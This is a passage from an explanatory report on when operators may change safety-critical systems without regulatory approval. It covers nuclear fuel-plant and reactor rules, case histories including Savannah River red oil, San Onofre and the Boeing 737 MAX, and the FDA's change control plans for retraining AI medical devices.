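| Dose to a worker | 100 rem or more | 25 to 100 rem |
| Dose to someone outside the controlled area | 25 rem or more | 5 to 25 rem |
| What the controls must achieve | Make the accident "highly unlikely", or bring the harm below these levels | Make the accident "unlikely", or bring the harm below these levels |

The operator can therefore comply through prevention, mitigation or both. The regulation does not define "highly unlikely" or "unlikely" numerically, but NRC guidance suggests less than one in 100,000 a year for "highly unlikely" and less than one in 10,000 a year for "unlikely". Any control needed to meet the standard, whether equipment or a human action, is an "item relied on for safety".

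Section 70.61 doesn't allow this choice for criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. Prevention must be the primary protection against it, even if thick walls would keep the dose low. Section 70.64 also requires defence in depth in the design of new facilities and new processes, as NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report on the Construction Authorization Request* (2005) for the Savannah River plant explains. The designer of a new plant may therefore need several layers of protection even if a single preventive control would make an accident highly unlikely.

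### Swapping a filter for a valve

Section 70.72 governs changes after a fuel plant has its licence. Suppose a plant heats plutonium powder in a furnace filled with a gas that contains hydrogen. An explosion is expected once in 1,000 years and would blow powder into the ventilation system. A filter limits the dose outside the site to 1 rem, but without it the dose would be 40 rem. (The example leaves out the workers, whom the filter might not protect.)

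The operator wants to stop relying on the filter. It proposes two independent gas detectors, each of which closes its own valve on the hydrogen supply. If the first fails one time in 20 and the second one time in ten, the frequency of explosions becomes

10⁻³ × 1/20 × 1/10 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year,

or once in 200,000 years. This meets the NRC's guideline for "highly unlikely", so either strategy satisfies 70.61. But the operator may make the swap alone only if it also meets every condition in 70.72.

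| The operator may act alone only if the change | How this swap could fail |
|---|---|
| Creates no new type of accident that would breach 70.61 if uncontrolled and that the summary of the safety analysis does not describe | A closed valve sends hydrogen into a duct where nobody has analysed an explosion |
| Uses no process, technology or control system with which the operator has no experience | The company has never used automatic gas detectors |
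| Removes no necessary item relied on for safety without at least an equivalent replacement of its safety function | The detectors cannot catch powder released by a spill or a fire |
| Does not alter an item that is the only one preventing or mitigating an accident that would breach 70.61 | The filter was the only control against the explosion |
| Does not conflict with a licence condition, an order or another part of the section | The licence requires the filter to be in service |

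Under the fourth condition, the operator needs an amendment to remove the filter, because the filter is the only control the analysis relies on for the explosion.

The third condition is harder to apply because "equivalent replacement" can be read in two ways. No gas detector can replace the filter if the filter's safety function is to catch powder, but the detectors might be an adequate replacement if its function is to keep this particular explosion within the limits of 70.61. The first reading seems safer, since a filter also protects against accidents that don't involve hydrogen. An operator that preferred the second would at least have to check every accident in its analysis for which the filter receives credit.

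Read literally, the conditions may also let the operator remove the filter in two steps without asking the NRC. The operator could first add the detectors, which does not alter the filter, and revise its analysis to rely on both. The filter would then no longer be the only control against the explosion. If the detectors alone made the explosion highly unlikely, and no other accident required the filter, it would no longer be necessary for compliance either. The operator might then remove it. An inspector who noticed could object that the two steps were really one change, but the operator has to send the NRC a brief summary of such changes only once a year, within 30 days of the end of the calendar year.

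The reactor rule closes this gap for any filter whose removal raises the dose by more than the minimal amount, regardless of what the operator installed beforehand. The fuel rule gives operators more freedom to choose between prevention and mitigation, so it depends more on their estimates of how often accidents will happen.

The NRC proposed a broad revision of Part 70 in 2026. The NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing* would also let companies license spent fuel reprocessing plants under Part 70. For at least some of these plants, the agency would judge safety using the existing system of integrated safety analyses and items relied on for safety, with some additions, which suggests that it intends to keep the basic approach. The package also covers the licensing of other fuel plants, so an operator planning a swap should check the final wording of both 70.61 and 70.72. The current conditions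 apply until a final rule takes effect. *Technical Descriptions to Aid Regulatory Considerations* (Fredrickson, MacLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) compiles information on chemical hazards to help the NRC review reprocessing plants.

### What did the NRC authorise at Savannah River?

The Savannah River plant was part of an agreement under which the United States and Russia would each dispose of 34 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium. Workers would purify the plutonium, mix it with uranium oxide and make the mixture into fuel for commercial reactors. The Energy Department owned the project, but a 1999 law made the NRC responsible for licensing it. The consortium Duke Cogema Stone & Webster (DCS) applied for the licence.

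A plutonium fuel plant needs two approvals. The first is the construction authorisation, which depends on the quality assurance programme and the "design bases" of the main safety systems, meaning what each system must do and within what limits. The applicant can rely on a preliminary design at this stage. The second is the licence to possess and use nuclear material, and the applicant must finish the integrated safety analysis to get it.

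DCS applied for the first approval in February 2001. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation Report on the Construction Authorization Request* (2002) shows that DCS already intended to rely on prevention for criticality. For the other accidents, the staff estimated that doses after mitigation would be at most about 0.5 rem for a worker elsewhere on the site and 0.003 rem for a member of the public. For a criticality accident, they estimated about 3 rem and 0.02 rem. All these doses are within the limits in 70.61, but a worker next to the equipment could receive far more in a criticality accident, and the rule requires criticality to be prevented regardless of the dose.

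The 2002 draft concluded that DCS had not yet met all the requirements for construction. It also left some questions for later, because the Energy Department had just decided to send the plant less pure plutonium, which required design changes. A revised *Draft Safety Evaluation Report* (2003) followed in April. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation Report* lists the release of hazardous chemicals from the plant's process cells as an accident for which DCS had yet to propose a safety strategy.

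These were changes to an application, so the rules on altering an approved safety case did not yet apply. The NRC staff could ask for a different strategy simply by declining to close an open question. That changed on 30 March 2005, when the NRC issued its *Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility Construction Authorization*, which required DCS to build the plant to the design bases in its application and to keep the commitments in a long list of letters.

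Only one condition of the authorisation explicitly required DCS to get the NRC's approval before making a change. It applied to raising certain criticality limits or extending the range of situations they covered. Another condition, on mitigation, required the air conditioning in the emergency control rooms to keep hazardous chemicals below a set concentration during an accident. No condition dealt specifically with "red oil", the chemical hazard that had divided the NRC's staff, although one of the listed letters contained answers to the staff's questions about it.

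### The dissent over red oil

The plant would purify plutonium using nitric acid and an organic solvent, tributyl phosphate. If the two meet at high temperature, they can form red oil. *Control of Red Oil Explosions in Defense Nuclear Facilities* (Robinson, Gutowski and Yeniscavich, 2003) describes red oil as a substance of varying composition that forms above 120°C and is relatively stable below 130°C. If it gets hotter, it can react faster and faster, give off gas and burst its vessel.

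Two red-oil explosions had already happened at an older plant at Savannah River, the first in an evaporator, according to Durant's *"Red Oil" Explosions at the Savannah River Plant*. *The Red-Oil Problem and Its Impact on Purex Safety* (Campbell and Mailen, 1988) dates the destructive incidents in its survey to 1953 and 1975.

The dispute over the new plant concerned another evaporator, which would recover nitric acid for reuse. A large vent would let gas escape from it and stop the pressure from bursting the vessel. DCS chose not to provide a vent big enough for this. Strosnider (2005), in *Notification of NMSS Licensing Action*, attributes the decision to the efficient design and operation of the unit. Strosnider directed the NRC office responsible for the review. He describes five other controls:

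- a safety margin in the rate at which evaporation cools the liquid
- a limit on the temperature
- a limit on how long organic material stays in contact with acid and radiation
- a supply of water-based liquid to add if the temperature rises too far
- a solvent mixture that resists the formation of red oil

As with the wall at the depot, whether this counts as choosing prevention over mitigation depends on which event is called the accident. A vent mitigates a runaway reaction by preventing an explosion. If the accident is the runaway reaction, DCS had given up its main means of mitigation and was relying almost entirely on prevention.

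Alexander Murray, the NRC's lead reviewer for chemical safety at the plant, thought DCS had not justified this. In January 2005 he filed a "differing professional opinion", a formal way for NRC staff to challenge a decision. In *Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) on Red Oil Events*, he asked the agency to make DCS justify its approach, or to impose the Energy Department's own strategy until DCS did so. At its existing plants, the Department limited the temperature and the amount of organic material, and fitted vents with a safety margin.

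Murray argued that for closed vessels such as this evaporator, DCS depended mainly on controlling a single quantity, the temperature. He had a point, because three of the five controls (the cooling margin, the temperature limit and the added liquid) work by keeping the evaporator cool. If the reaction could start at a lower temperature than DCS assumed, perhaps because of impurities, all three might be inadequate at once. DCS had promised more research on the starting temperature and the effect of impurities.

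The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards shared part of this concern. It found the technical basis unclear for DCS's claim that vents and added liquid could keep temperatures below 125°C. It nevertheless advised the NRC to let construction proceed.

Strosnider decided to issue the authorisation before a panel had considered Murray's case. He argued that DCS could correct its strategy later without rebuilding the plant. It could bring a separator that removed organic liquid up to the standard for an item relied on for safety. It could also use sensors to detect organic material and stop the flow into the evaporator. Both options would strengthen prevention by keeping the solvent away from the heat, but would not add the larger vent.

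The panel finished its report in February 2007, almost two years after the authorisation. According to *Decision on Differing Professional Opinion Appeal Involving Red Oil Events* (Reyes, 2007), the panel agreed that an explosion could have serious consequences and that significant technical questions remained. The reviewing staff, the advisory committee and an outside contractor had reached the same conclusion. The panel still recommended leaving the authorisation in place and dealing with the questions in the licence review.

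Murray appealed, saying it was contradictory to accept his concerns but take no action on the authorisation. He also complained that managers had commented against him during the review and then moved him mainly to other work, which he thought looked like retaliation. Reyes, the NRC's most senior staff official, praised Murray's submission as well researched but rejected the appeal in November 2007. NRC's *DPO 2005-002 Case File* (2008) shows that the whole process took almost three years.

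The NRC's legal position was sound. The first approval needed only a preliminary design, DCS could not bring in plutonium without the second, and the company bore the cost if its research failed. The panel's contractor had not found that a later correction would be particularly expensive. But a regulator will probably find it harder to demand a major change once a company has built the equipment, even if it has the legal power. A condition requiring DCS to settle the red-oil strategy before installing the evaporator would have addressed much of Murray's concern and allowed the rest of the construction to go ahead.

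A 2026 NRC proposal would give some other fuel plants more freedom to build early. Construction before approval would no longer be grounds for refusing a licence, except at enrichment and reprocessing plants. Companies would build at their own risk, and more disputes like this one could arise after they have spent the money.

### Did the strategy change after authorisation?

The recorded change in the red-oil strategy after March 2005 was from one set of preventive measures to another. By April 2007 DCS had adopted a separator as safety equipment, much as Strosnider had suggested. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Risk Assessment of Red Oil Excursions in the MOX Facility* (2007) describes a three-part strategy, the first part of which was to keep solvent away from acid and heated equipment.

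Murray was unimpressed, because DCS had previously told the NRC that a separator of this kind would fail at least once a year, judging by experience in France and elsewhere. If so, it would do little to make an explosion highly unlikely. At one failure a year, the remaining controls could together fail no more than once in every 100,000 separator failures if the plant was to meet the NRC's guideline. Murray also thought the Brookhaven results showed that the proposed strategies probably would not make an explosion highly unlikely, even though Brookhaven had assumed that the underlying design was adequate.

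DCS did not obtain a fresh construction authorisation for the separator. The NRC staff considered the revised strategy as part of the licence application DCS had submitted in September 2006, and published their final evaluation in December 2010. World Nuclear News' *NRC terminates US MOX plant authorisation* reports the staff's conclusion that operating the plant would not pose an undue risk to workers or the public.

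The NRC also amended the authorisation itself three times before extending its term, according to the NRC's *Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility Licensing*. The amendments of 2006 and 2008 covered a new company name and revisions to the quality assurance programme. The more substantial amendment of August 2011 added a reference to the design basis in the licence application, which brought the authorisation closer to the current design, and removed the condition on the control-room air conditioning.

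Removing the condition on air conditioning is the closest example in the record of a move away from mitigation, since the air conditioning would have reduced the harm to operators after a chemical release. But the agency mentions no preventive measure that replaced it, and removing a condition does not necessarily mean removing the equipment. This amendment is therefore not evidence that a regulator approved a switch from mitigation to prevention.

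NRC's *License Application for the Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility* also lists summaries of other facility changes that the company filed in January 2015 and January 2017, along with updated summaries of the safety analysis. The dates fit the annual deadline in 70.72, so the company had probably judged that these changes did not need approval. They could include small exchanges of one control for another.

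Nobody learned whether the red-oil strategy worked. The Energy Department cancelled the contract in October 2018, and the NRC terminated the authorisation in February 2019. The plant was unfinished, the NRC had not issued an operating licence, and no plutonium had arrived.

### Hydrogen in the pipes at Hanford

The Energy Department moved in the opposite direction at Hanford in Washington State, where it planned a plant to turn radioactive waste from plutonium production into glass. Radiation in the waste splits water and releases hydrogen. If the waste stops flowing, the gas can collect in the pipes and explode. The early design relied on preventing this, for example by flushing the pipes. Around 2010, the Department adopted an approach that accepted explosions in some pipes if calculations showed the pipes would survive.

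Relying on a thick pipe avoided the many valves, instruments and flushing systems that prevention would have needed, any of which could fail and need repair in a highly radioactive area. A thick pipe is passive, so it ranks high in the Department's order of preference even though it does not prevent the explosion.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that advises the Department, questioned the change. The designers wanted to choose the pipes based on a risk model's estimates of how often and how severely hydrogen would explode. The Board doubted that the model and its assumptions were reliable enough for this, particularly because the Department had no established standard for using such models in design.

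To see why those assumptions matter, suppose that with good prevention, a pipe has an explosion once in 1,000 years on average, and any explosion breaks it. Under the new approach, it has an explosion once in ten years but survives 99 times out of 100. Either way, it breaks once in 1,000 years. Over 40 years under the new approach, though, the pipe would have about four explosions. If each one weakens the metal slightly, the estimate of 99 in 100 may no longer hold by the fourth. Radiation would also make it hard for workers to inspect the pipe between explosions.

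The Department controls changes at its nuclear facilities through the "unreviewed safety question" process, in section 830.203 of its regulations. The contractor that runs a facility needs the Department's approval for any change that could make an analysed accident or malfunction more likely or more harmful, create a different type of accident or malfunction, or reduce a margin of safety. This test closely resembles the one the NRC dropped from the reactor rule in 1999. The process also applies if the contractor finds that the existing analysis may be wrong, even when nothing has changed at the facility. The contractor must then put the facility in a safe condition, tell the Department and evaluate the problem.

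The test is written for facilities with an approved safety analysis. The Hanford plant was still under construction and had only a preliminary one, which also needed the Department's approval. At a finished plant, the hydrogen change would need approval under the test because explosions in the pipes could become more likely. Removing a filter in exchange for better prevention would also need approval, because the consequences of an accident could become worse. The Department's test is stricter than the current reactor rule about which changes need approval, because it makes no allowance for a "minimal" increase.

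However, the Department is less independent of its contractor than the NRC is of a reactor operator. It owns the Hanford plant, pays for it and wants it to work, and it decides whether to approve a change in safety strategy. The Safety Board can investigate and make public recommendations, but it can't veto the decision, whereas the outside regulator at Savannah River could have refused the licence if DCS had failed to answer the questions about red oil. The Board's main power at Hanford was to make the Department explain itself in public, and that explanation depended largely on a risk model the Board did not trust.

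## What has gone wrong with changes made without approval?

At Savannah River and Hanford, officials argued about the safety strategy before either plant was running. Most changes that operators make on their own get no such attention, and outsiders usually examine one only after something has gone wrong. The failures they have found have three causes, which the petrol depot can illustrate.

- **A wrong answer to the threshold question.** The depot's engineers know that a new pump will fill the tank faster than the safety analysis assumes, but they wrongly decide that the regulator does not need to review it.
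- **A right answer based on a faulty analysis.** The engineers calculate that a new valve closes as fast as the old one. If so, it needs no approval, but in reality it takes five times as long.
- **A change that nobody recognises as a change.** The night shift gets into the habit of running the existing pump faster, and nobody thinks of this as a modification.

A clearer threshold helps mainly with wrong answers. It does nothing about a valve that nobody tested properly or a habit that nobody reported.

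### Millstone: moving fuel too soon

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, though less as time passes. During refuelling, operators therefore wait before moving used fuel into a storage pool, where a cooling system must remove the heat.

NRC's *EA-96-151* (1999), a notice of violation, describes two cases covered by the safety analysis report for Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut. In the normal case, the operator would move part of the core, usually a third, to the spent fuel pool at least 150 hours after shutdown, and the pool's own heat exchangers could provide enough cooling. In the abnormal case, the operator would move the whole core at least 250 hours after shutdown, and the pool would also need cooling from a second system, which normally cooled the shut-down reactor.

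In practice the company often moved the whole core sooner. Between 1974 and 1991 it did so before 250 hours in ten refuelling outages, and before 150 hours in seven of those. By a common approximation, a core gives off about 20 per cent more heat at 150 hours than at 250. A whole core gives off roughly three times as much heat as the third of a core that the pool's heat exchangers were meant to handle alone.

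Nobody considered whether the early transfers needed approval. The NRC found that the company had not evaluated them under 50.59. From 1980 to 1991, staff also connected the two cooling systems without a written procedure.

The issue of refuelling practices at Millstone was raised in June 1992. The company later sought a licence amendment on these practices, and George Galatis, one of its engineers, joined a citizens' group called We the People in asking the NRC to refuse it. According to NRC (1996), they alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years. The questions about Millstone led the NRC to begin reviewing 50.59 in 1995 and eventually to rewrite the rule.

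The NRC found "careless disregard" of its requirements. It found no actual safety consequences, because the pool never exceeded its temperature limit and the two cooling systems together could always remove the heat. But in most of the outages the heat exceeded what the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove, so the pool depended on an arrangement that had no procedure. The NRC did not fine the company for the early transfers because they were all too old to penalise. It had already fined the company $2.1 million in 1997 for other violations at Millstone, which it blamed on the same poor safety culture, and all three reactors there had been shut for about two years.

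The violation was in the timing of the core moves, though the NRC encouraged moving the whole core at every refuelling, which can reduce other risks during a shutdown.

Prior approval might not have caught this, because the NRC reviewed the pool's cooling while the early transfers were going on and missed them. In June 1988 the company applied for an amendment to store more fuel in the same pool. In its application it analysed transfers after 150 and 250 hours, as if these were its real practice. According to the NRC, nobody who prepared or reviewed the application questioned whether they were. Eight days before applying, the company had told NRC staff that it routinely moved the whole core, but it did not state in the application how early the transfers began.

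A direct request to move fuel sooner would probably have gone better. A reviewer could have compared the extra heat with the cooling available, and might well have agreed on condition that the company wrote a procedure. Approval could have fixed the problem, but only if somebody at the plant had first noticed that practice no longer matched the analysis.

In their 1997 paper, the NRC staff tried to limit how long such a mismatch could last once an operator had found it. If the operator passed up the first reasonable opportunity to correct it, the staff would treat the mismatch as a "de facto change" that needed a 50.59 evaluation. This approach could not address the years before 1992, when the mismatch went unreported.

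### San Onofre: new steam generators

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The tubes are part of the barrier that holds in radioactive material, so even a small leak matters.

Southern California Edison had two working reactors at San Onofre, each with two steam generators that were wearing out. It ordered four replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as part of a project expected to cost about $680 million. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, up from 9,350. The new tubes were made of an improved alloy, and the bars that stop them vibrating were redesigned.

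Edison wanted to avoid a licence amendment for the design, so when it invited bids, it specified generators that it could install under 50.59 and asked the supplier for an engineering evaluation to justify this. Critics later suspected that Edison had designed the generators to escape scrutiny. The NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2015) answered that an operator may design a change to stay below the threshold, since a change that meets none of the eight criteria should still be adequately safe. That is reasonable as long as the operator has made the change smaller, rather than only describing it that way.

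Edison needed amendments to its technical specifications for inspecting and repairing the tubes and for the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident, and the NRC approved them in June 2009. Edison's engineers screened everything else and found three changes in methods of calculation that needed a full evaluation. They concluded that none of the three required approval.

NRC inspectors checked this work shortly before the first installation and found nothing wrong. The agency's internal investigator, the Office of the Inspector General, later examined how they had done the inspection. Its report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), describes a team of three. Two had qualified as inspectors about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training. The steam generators were one of 35 items they sampled. The inspector responsible remembered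 spending two or three days on them, and it was about his second inspection of this kind.

On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of Unit 3's new generators leaked after 11 months of operation, and the operators shut the reactor down. Eight tubes then failed pressure tests, so they might have broken in some accidents. Inspections also found unexpected wear in Unit 2. Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close both reactors permanently.

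The flow of steam and water had made the tubes vibrate and rub against each other. Mitsubishi's computer model, FIT-III, had miscalculated that flow, so the design had much less margin against vibration than the engineers thought. According to NRC (2013), Edison's own staff repeatedly questioned the model but finally accepted the design, and Mitsubishi did not rigorously evaluate all the concerns of the consultants it had hired.

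### Did San Onofre need an amendment?

Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report* reports how Edison defended itself after the NRC's first report on the leak. The company pointed out that the NRC had found that Edison had properly reviewed its design changes under 50.59, and that similar changes were common in replacement generators.

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC to order Edison to apply for a licence amendment. The NRC replied in 2015 that the request no longer had any point because the reactors had closed. It still concluded that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with 50.59. The only breach of the rule it identified was minor, a poor written justification for using a different program to calculate stresses.

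The NRC blamed Edison's control of the design. Companies must verify a design before they apply the eight criteria to it, and Edison had failed to verify the calculations of flow and vibration. The agency rated the safety significance of this failure as low to moderate for Unit 3 and very low for Unit 2, whose tubes had not leaked. On this account, the engineers at San Onofre reached the right answer from a faulty analysis. They compared the new generators with the old ones honestly, but they relied on a model that did not match the real new generators.

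The NRC Office of the Inspector General found no assurance that the 2009 inspectors had reached the correct conclusion. It identified at least 14 changes to calculation methods that Edison's screening had not listed. Some of these might not have needed approval, but by 2014 the NRC no longer had enough information to tell. The acting head of its reactor office said he could not determine whether Edison had needed an amendment.

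Even the minor breach was disputed. Edison's new stress program needed earlier NRC approval for the "intended application", but the inspectors had accepted it because other plants had used it in "similar applications". One of the inspectors later agreed that the inspection plan was "probably flawed" on this point. The NRC's regional office defended the decision by citing an approved use of the program for pipes at another plant. Two NRC specialists in 50.59 reviewed the matter and thought the agency should not have closed it.

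The most serious gap was that the safety analysis report did not describe how engineers had modelled the flow in the original generators. Under the rule, a change of method counts as a departure only if the report describes the original method, so Edison could adopt any flow model without triggering the criterion on methods. The criterion therefore didn't cover the calculation that ruined the plant. Stricter wording would not have helped, because the report was incomplete.

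### Would a reviewer have found the flaw?

NRC officials disagreed about this too. Two retired managers of its western region told the Inspector General that the agency would not have approved the generators as designed. One of them pointed out that the acceptance criterion for the void fraction, the share of the volume taken up by steam, was 95 per cent, and no other plant was above 90. He thought a reviewer would have noticed this and asked Edison to explain it. But the former head of the reactor office said that 50.59 was not meant to stop a company from buying bad equipment, and that choosing good generators was not the NRC's job.

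The retired managers had the benefit of hindsight, and a reviewer who asked about the 95 per cent might have received a confident answer based on FIT-III. The investigation after the leak provides better evidence. A member of the NRC's team ran an independent model of the generators and found inconsistencies with the model used for the design. A review before installation would have had a good chance of finding the flaw if it had included a similar calculation, and a smaller one if the staff had only read Edison's documents. The NRC does not always run its own calculations when it reviews an amendment.

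If it had reviewed the change, the NRC could also have refused to let the plant start up with the new generators until it had a satisfactory answer. Edison's engineers who had doubts could raise objections, but their company could overrule them.

After the leak, the agency reviewed its own performance and identified 17 actions on eight topics, including earlier identification of design problems and better assurance that plants comply with 50.59 (NRC, 2015). One idea was to flag major modifications so that technical experts could inspect them before the plant ran. The inspection would provide some of the scrutiny of a licence amendment without making the operator wait for permission.

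### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the nuclear cases, the Boeing 737 MAX case involved a change made before certification. Boeing was still applying to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and the question was whether it had to show a later version of one function to the FAA engineers who had seen an earlier version.

That function was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In the early safety assessment, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act again after the pilots corrected the movement.

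Boeing regarded high speed as the more critical condition and judged that the larger movement at low speed did not make the hazard worse. It did not send the FAA documents detailing the change. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

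A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS repeatedly. The FAA grounded the aeroplane for 20 months.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS piecemeal, with separate groups knowing parts of it. The documents Boeing submitted did not present the function as a whole. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about how MCAS worked.

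Boeing therefore gave the wrong answer about whether the FAA's engineers needed to see the change. The analysis behind that answer was also weak, because it relied on pilots to recognise a false activation and counter it quickly. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The US House of Representatives committee report *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) revealed that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

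According to the technical review, FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have required a special review of it, because it used the tail in an unusual way, and that might have exposed the danger. The FAA's response to the first crash gives some reason to doubt that it would have acted quickly enough. By then it knew much more about MCAS and estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it still let the aeroplane fly while Boeing worked on the software. Even so, the certification engineers never got the chance to decide whether to require a special review.

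### What did the 2016 audit find?

Two years after its San Onofre inquiry, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General examined how the NRC oversees 50.59 at all operating reactors. From February to June 2016, its auditors read the rule, the guidance and inspection reports. They also spoke to NRC staff at headquarters and in all four regions, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which is an industry group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry. *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) reports two main findings.

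One problem was that people within the NRC did not share what they knew about the rule. Inspectors found the industry's guide hard to use, particularly on what counts as "more than minimal". One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. The branch in charge of the 50.59 process did not know about most of these difficulties and thought the guide was the best available. A study by another branch had reportedly found that training for inspectors was ineffective, but nobody had sent it to the branch in charge.

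The other finding was that some inspectors with more than ten years' experience had received no formal training on 50.59 since they first qualified. After San Onofre, the branch in charge had asked for a one-hour course and a 16-hour workshop. The NRC introduced a one- to two-hour online refresher, and its staff disagreed about whether anyone would have to repeat it.

The auditors recommended more structured management of the process, with clearer guidance and better communication, and recurring training on the rule. NRC management agreed with both recommendations. These are sensible remedies when inspectors interpret the rule differently, but they would have helped less at Millstone, where there was no evaluation for an inspector to read.

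The audit also recorded that, from October 2016, the agency's headquarters would stop reviewing operators' two-yearly summaries of their 50.59 evaluations. Managers said inspections were enough. The earlier inquiry suggests that the reviews had not been very effective. It looked at the latest updates to 21 safety analysis reports and found that NRC staff had reviewed only five within the required 90 days. Only two of the reviews mentioned the 50.59 summaries, which staff were supposed to consider at the same time.

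### How often do these decisions go wrong?

In 2015, NRC staff estimated that licensees carry out about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, of which about five lead to full evaluations. Licensees apply for an amendment solely because of the eight criteria only about once every ten years per site. For a site with two reactors, that is about 9,500 screenings and 100 evaluations for each such application.

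Under the procedure in force in 2009, inspectors visited each site every three years and examined 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 changes that the operator had screened out. In that time, a two-reactor site would produce about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings, so inspectors would read between a fifth and two-fifths of the evaluations but less than 1 per cent of the screenings. At San Onofre, the screening omitted 14 changes of method.

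The former head of the reactor office told the Inspector General that a review of 12 years of inspections had produced 138 findings about 50.59, all of low safety significance. If inspectors visited about 60 sites four times each in that period and followed the 2009 procedure, they would have read about 4,300 to 8,900 files, or 30 to 65 for each finding. This is only a rough guide to how often operators make mistakes, because some findings may have come from other kinds of inspection and inspectors choose files that look important. They can also miss errors, as they did at San Onofre.

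The three cases don't give a failure rate, because people investigate failures but not uneventful changes. Of the 65 American reactors with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and six had done so after an amendment. The former head of the reactor office took the 53 as evidence that the rule works, since the NRC had not had a problem with the others. The 53 replacements are fairly good evidence that most replacement generators are sound, but weaker evidence that the operators' evaluations were correct, because a generator can run well for decades after a careless evaluation. Millstone moved fuel too early for 17 years without an accident, and its refuelling would have counted as a success until somebody complained.

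## May an approved AI medical device, vehicle or other high-risk system be changed without new approval?

A steam generator can stay in place for decades, whereas the developer of an AI product may want to retrain its model several times a year. Retraining adjusts the model with new data. It can also change how the product behaves in situations the developer was not trying to improve and may not be able to predict.

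Regulators let companies make many changes to approved high-risk AI systems without a new approval. In the United States, a company can ask the regulator to approve changes to a medical device in advance. The EU's AI Act will have a similar exemption. California requires approval for certain changes to driverless cars, but not for installing a new driving model.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe that safety engineers have historically treated the decision to deploy a system as the critical one and given later updates less scrutiny. This is easier to defend for a product that rarely changes than for one that may have been updated ten times since approval.

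### How can a device maker get changes approved in advance?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes for reviewing medical devices before they go on sale. "Premarket approval" is for the riskiest devices, "510(k)" is for devices similar to one already on the market, and "De Novo" is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Once a device is on sale, the company generally has to file a new submission before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

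Retraining could often have such an effect. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the number of AI devices with FDA authorisation grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. If manufacturers retrained the model in each device twice a year and had to apply each time, the FDA would receive about 2,500 applications a year for retraining alone.

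The FDA suggested a way to avoid this in a 2019 discussion paper, issued final guidance in 2024 and published the current version in August 2025. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with its device application, listing future changes and how it will test each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts.

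One part describes the planned modifications, such as retraining the model on new scans from the makes of scanner the device already supports. Another is a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each modification. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, stresses that the company must fix its acceptance criteria beforehand, so that it can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks. For example, retraining on scans from large city hospitals might make a device more accurate there but less accurate in rural clinics with older equipment.

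If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the company can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

The FDA is therefore authorising versions of the device that don't exist yet. It judges how the company will test a change instead of judging the change itself. The NRC's proposed approval of validation programmes for reactor models would work the same way.

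### One retraining inside the plan and one outside it

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, without surgery. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route with a change control plan, and the company later updated the model under that plan. The model is "locked", meaning it does not learn while hospitals use it and changes only when the company replaces it.

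*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). The company had to test it on patients who were not in the training data, because a model can score well on patients it has already seen and still diagnose new ones poorly. The company also had to compare the two versions in subgroups of patients and confirm that the new one was not inferior, which normally means that it is worse by no more than a margin set in advance.

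In a hypothetical example, such a plan requires a sensitivity of at least 75 per cent and a specificity of at least 85 per cent. The company tests the retrained model on 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. The model correctly identifies 158 of the first group (79 per cent) and 176 of the second (88 per cent). If it also passes the subgroup comparisons, the company can release it without asking the FDA for new approval.

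If the model had cleared only 166 (83 per cent) of the patients without the disease, the company could not have released it under the plan, even if the model had identified every patient with the disease. As with the eight criteria in the American reactor rule, a gain on one measure does not make up for a failure on another.

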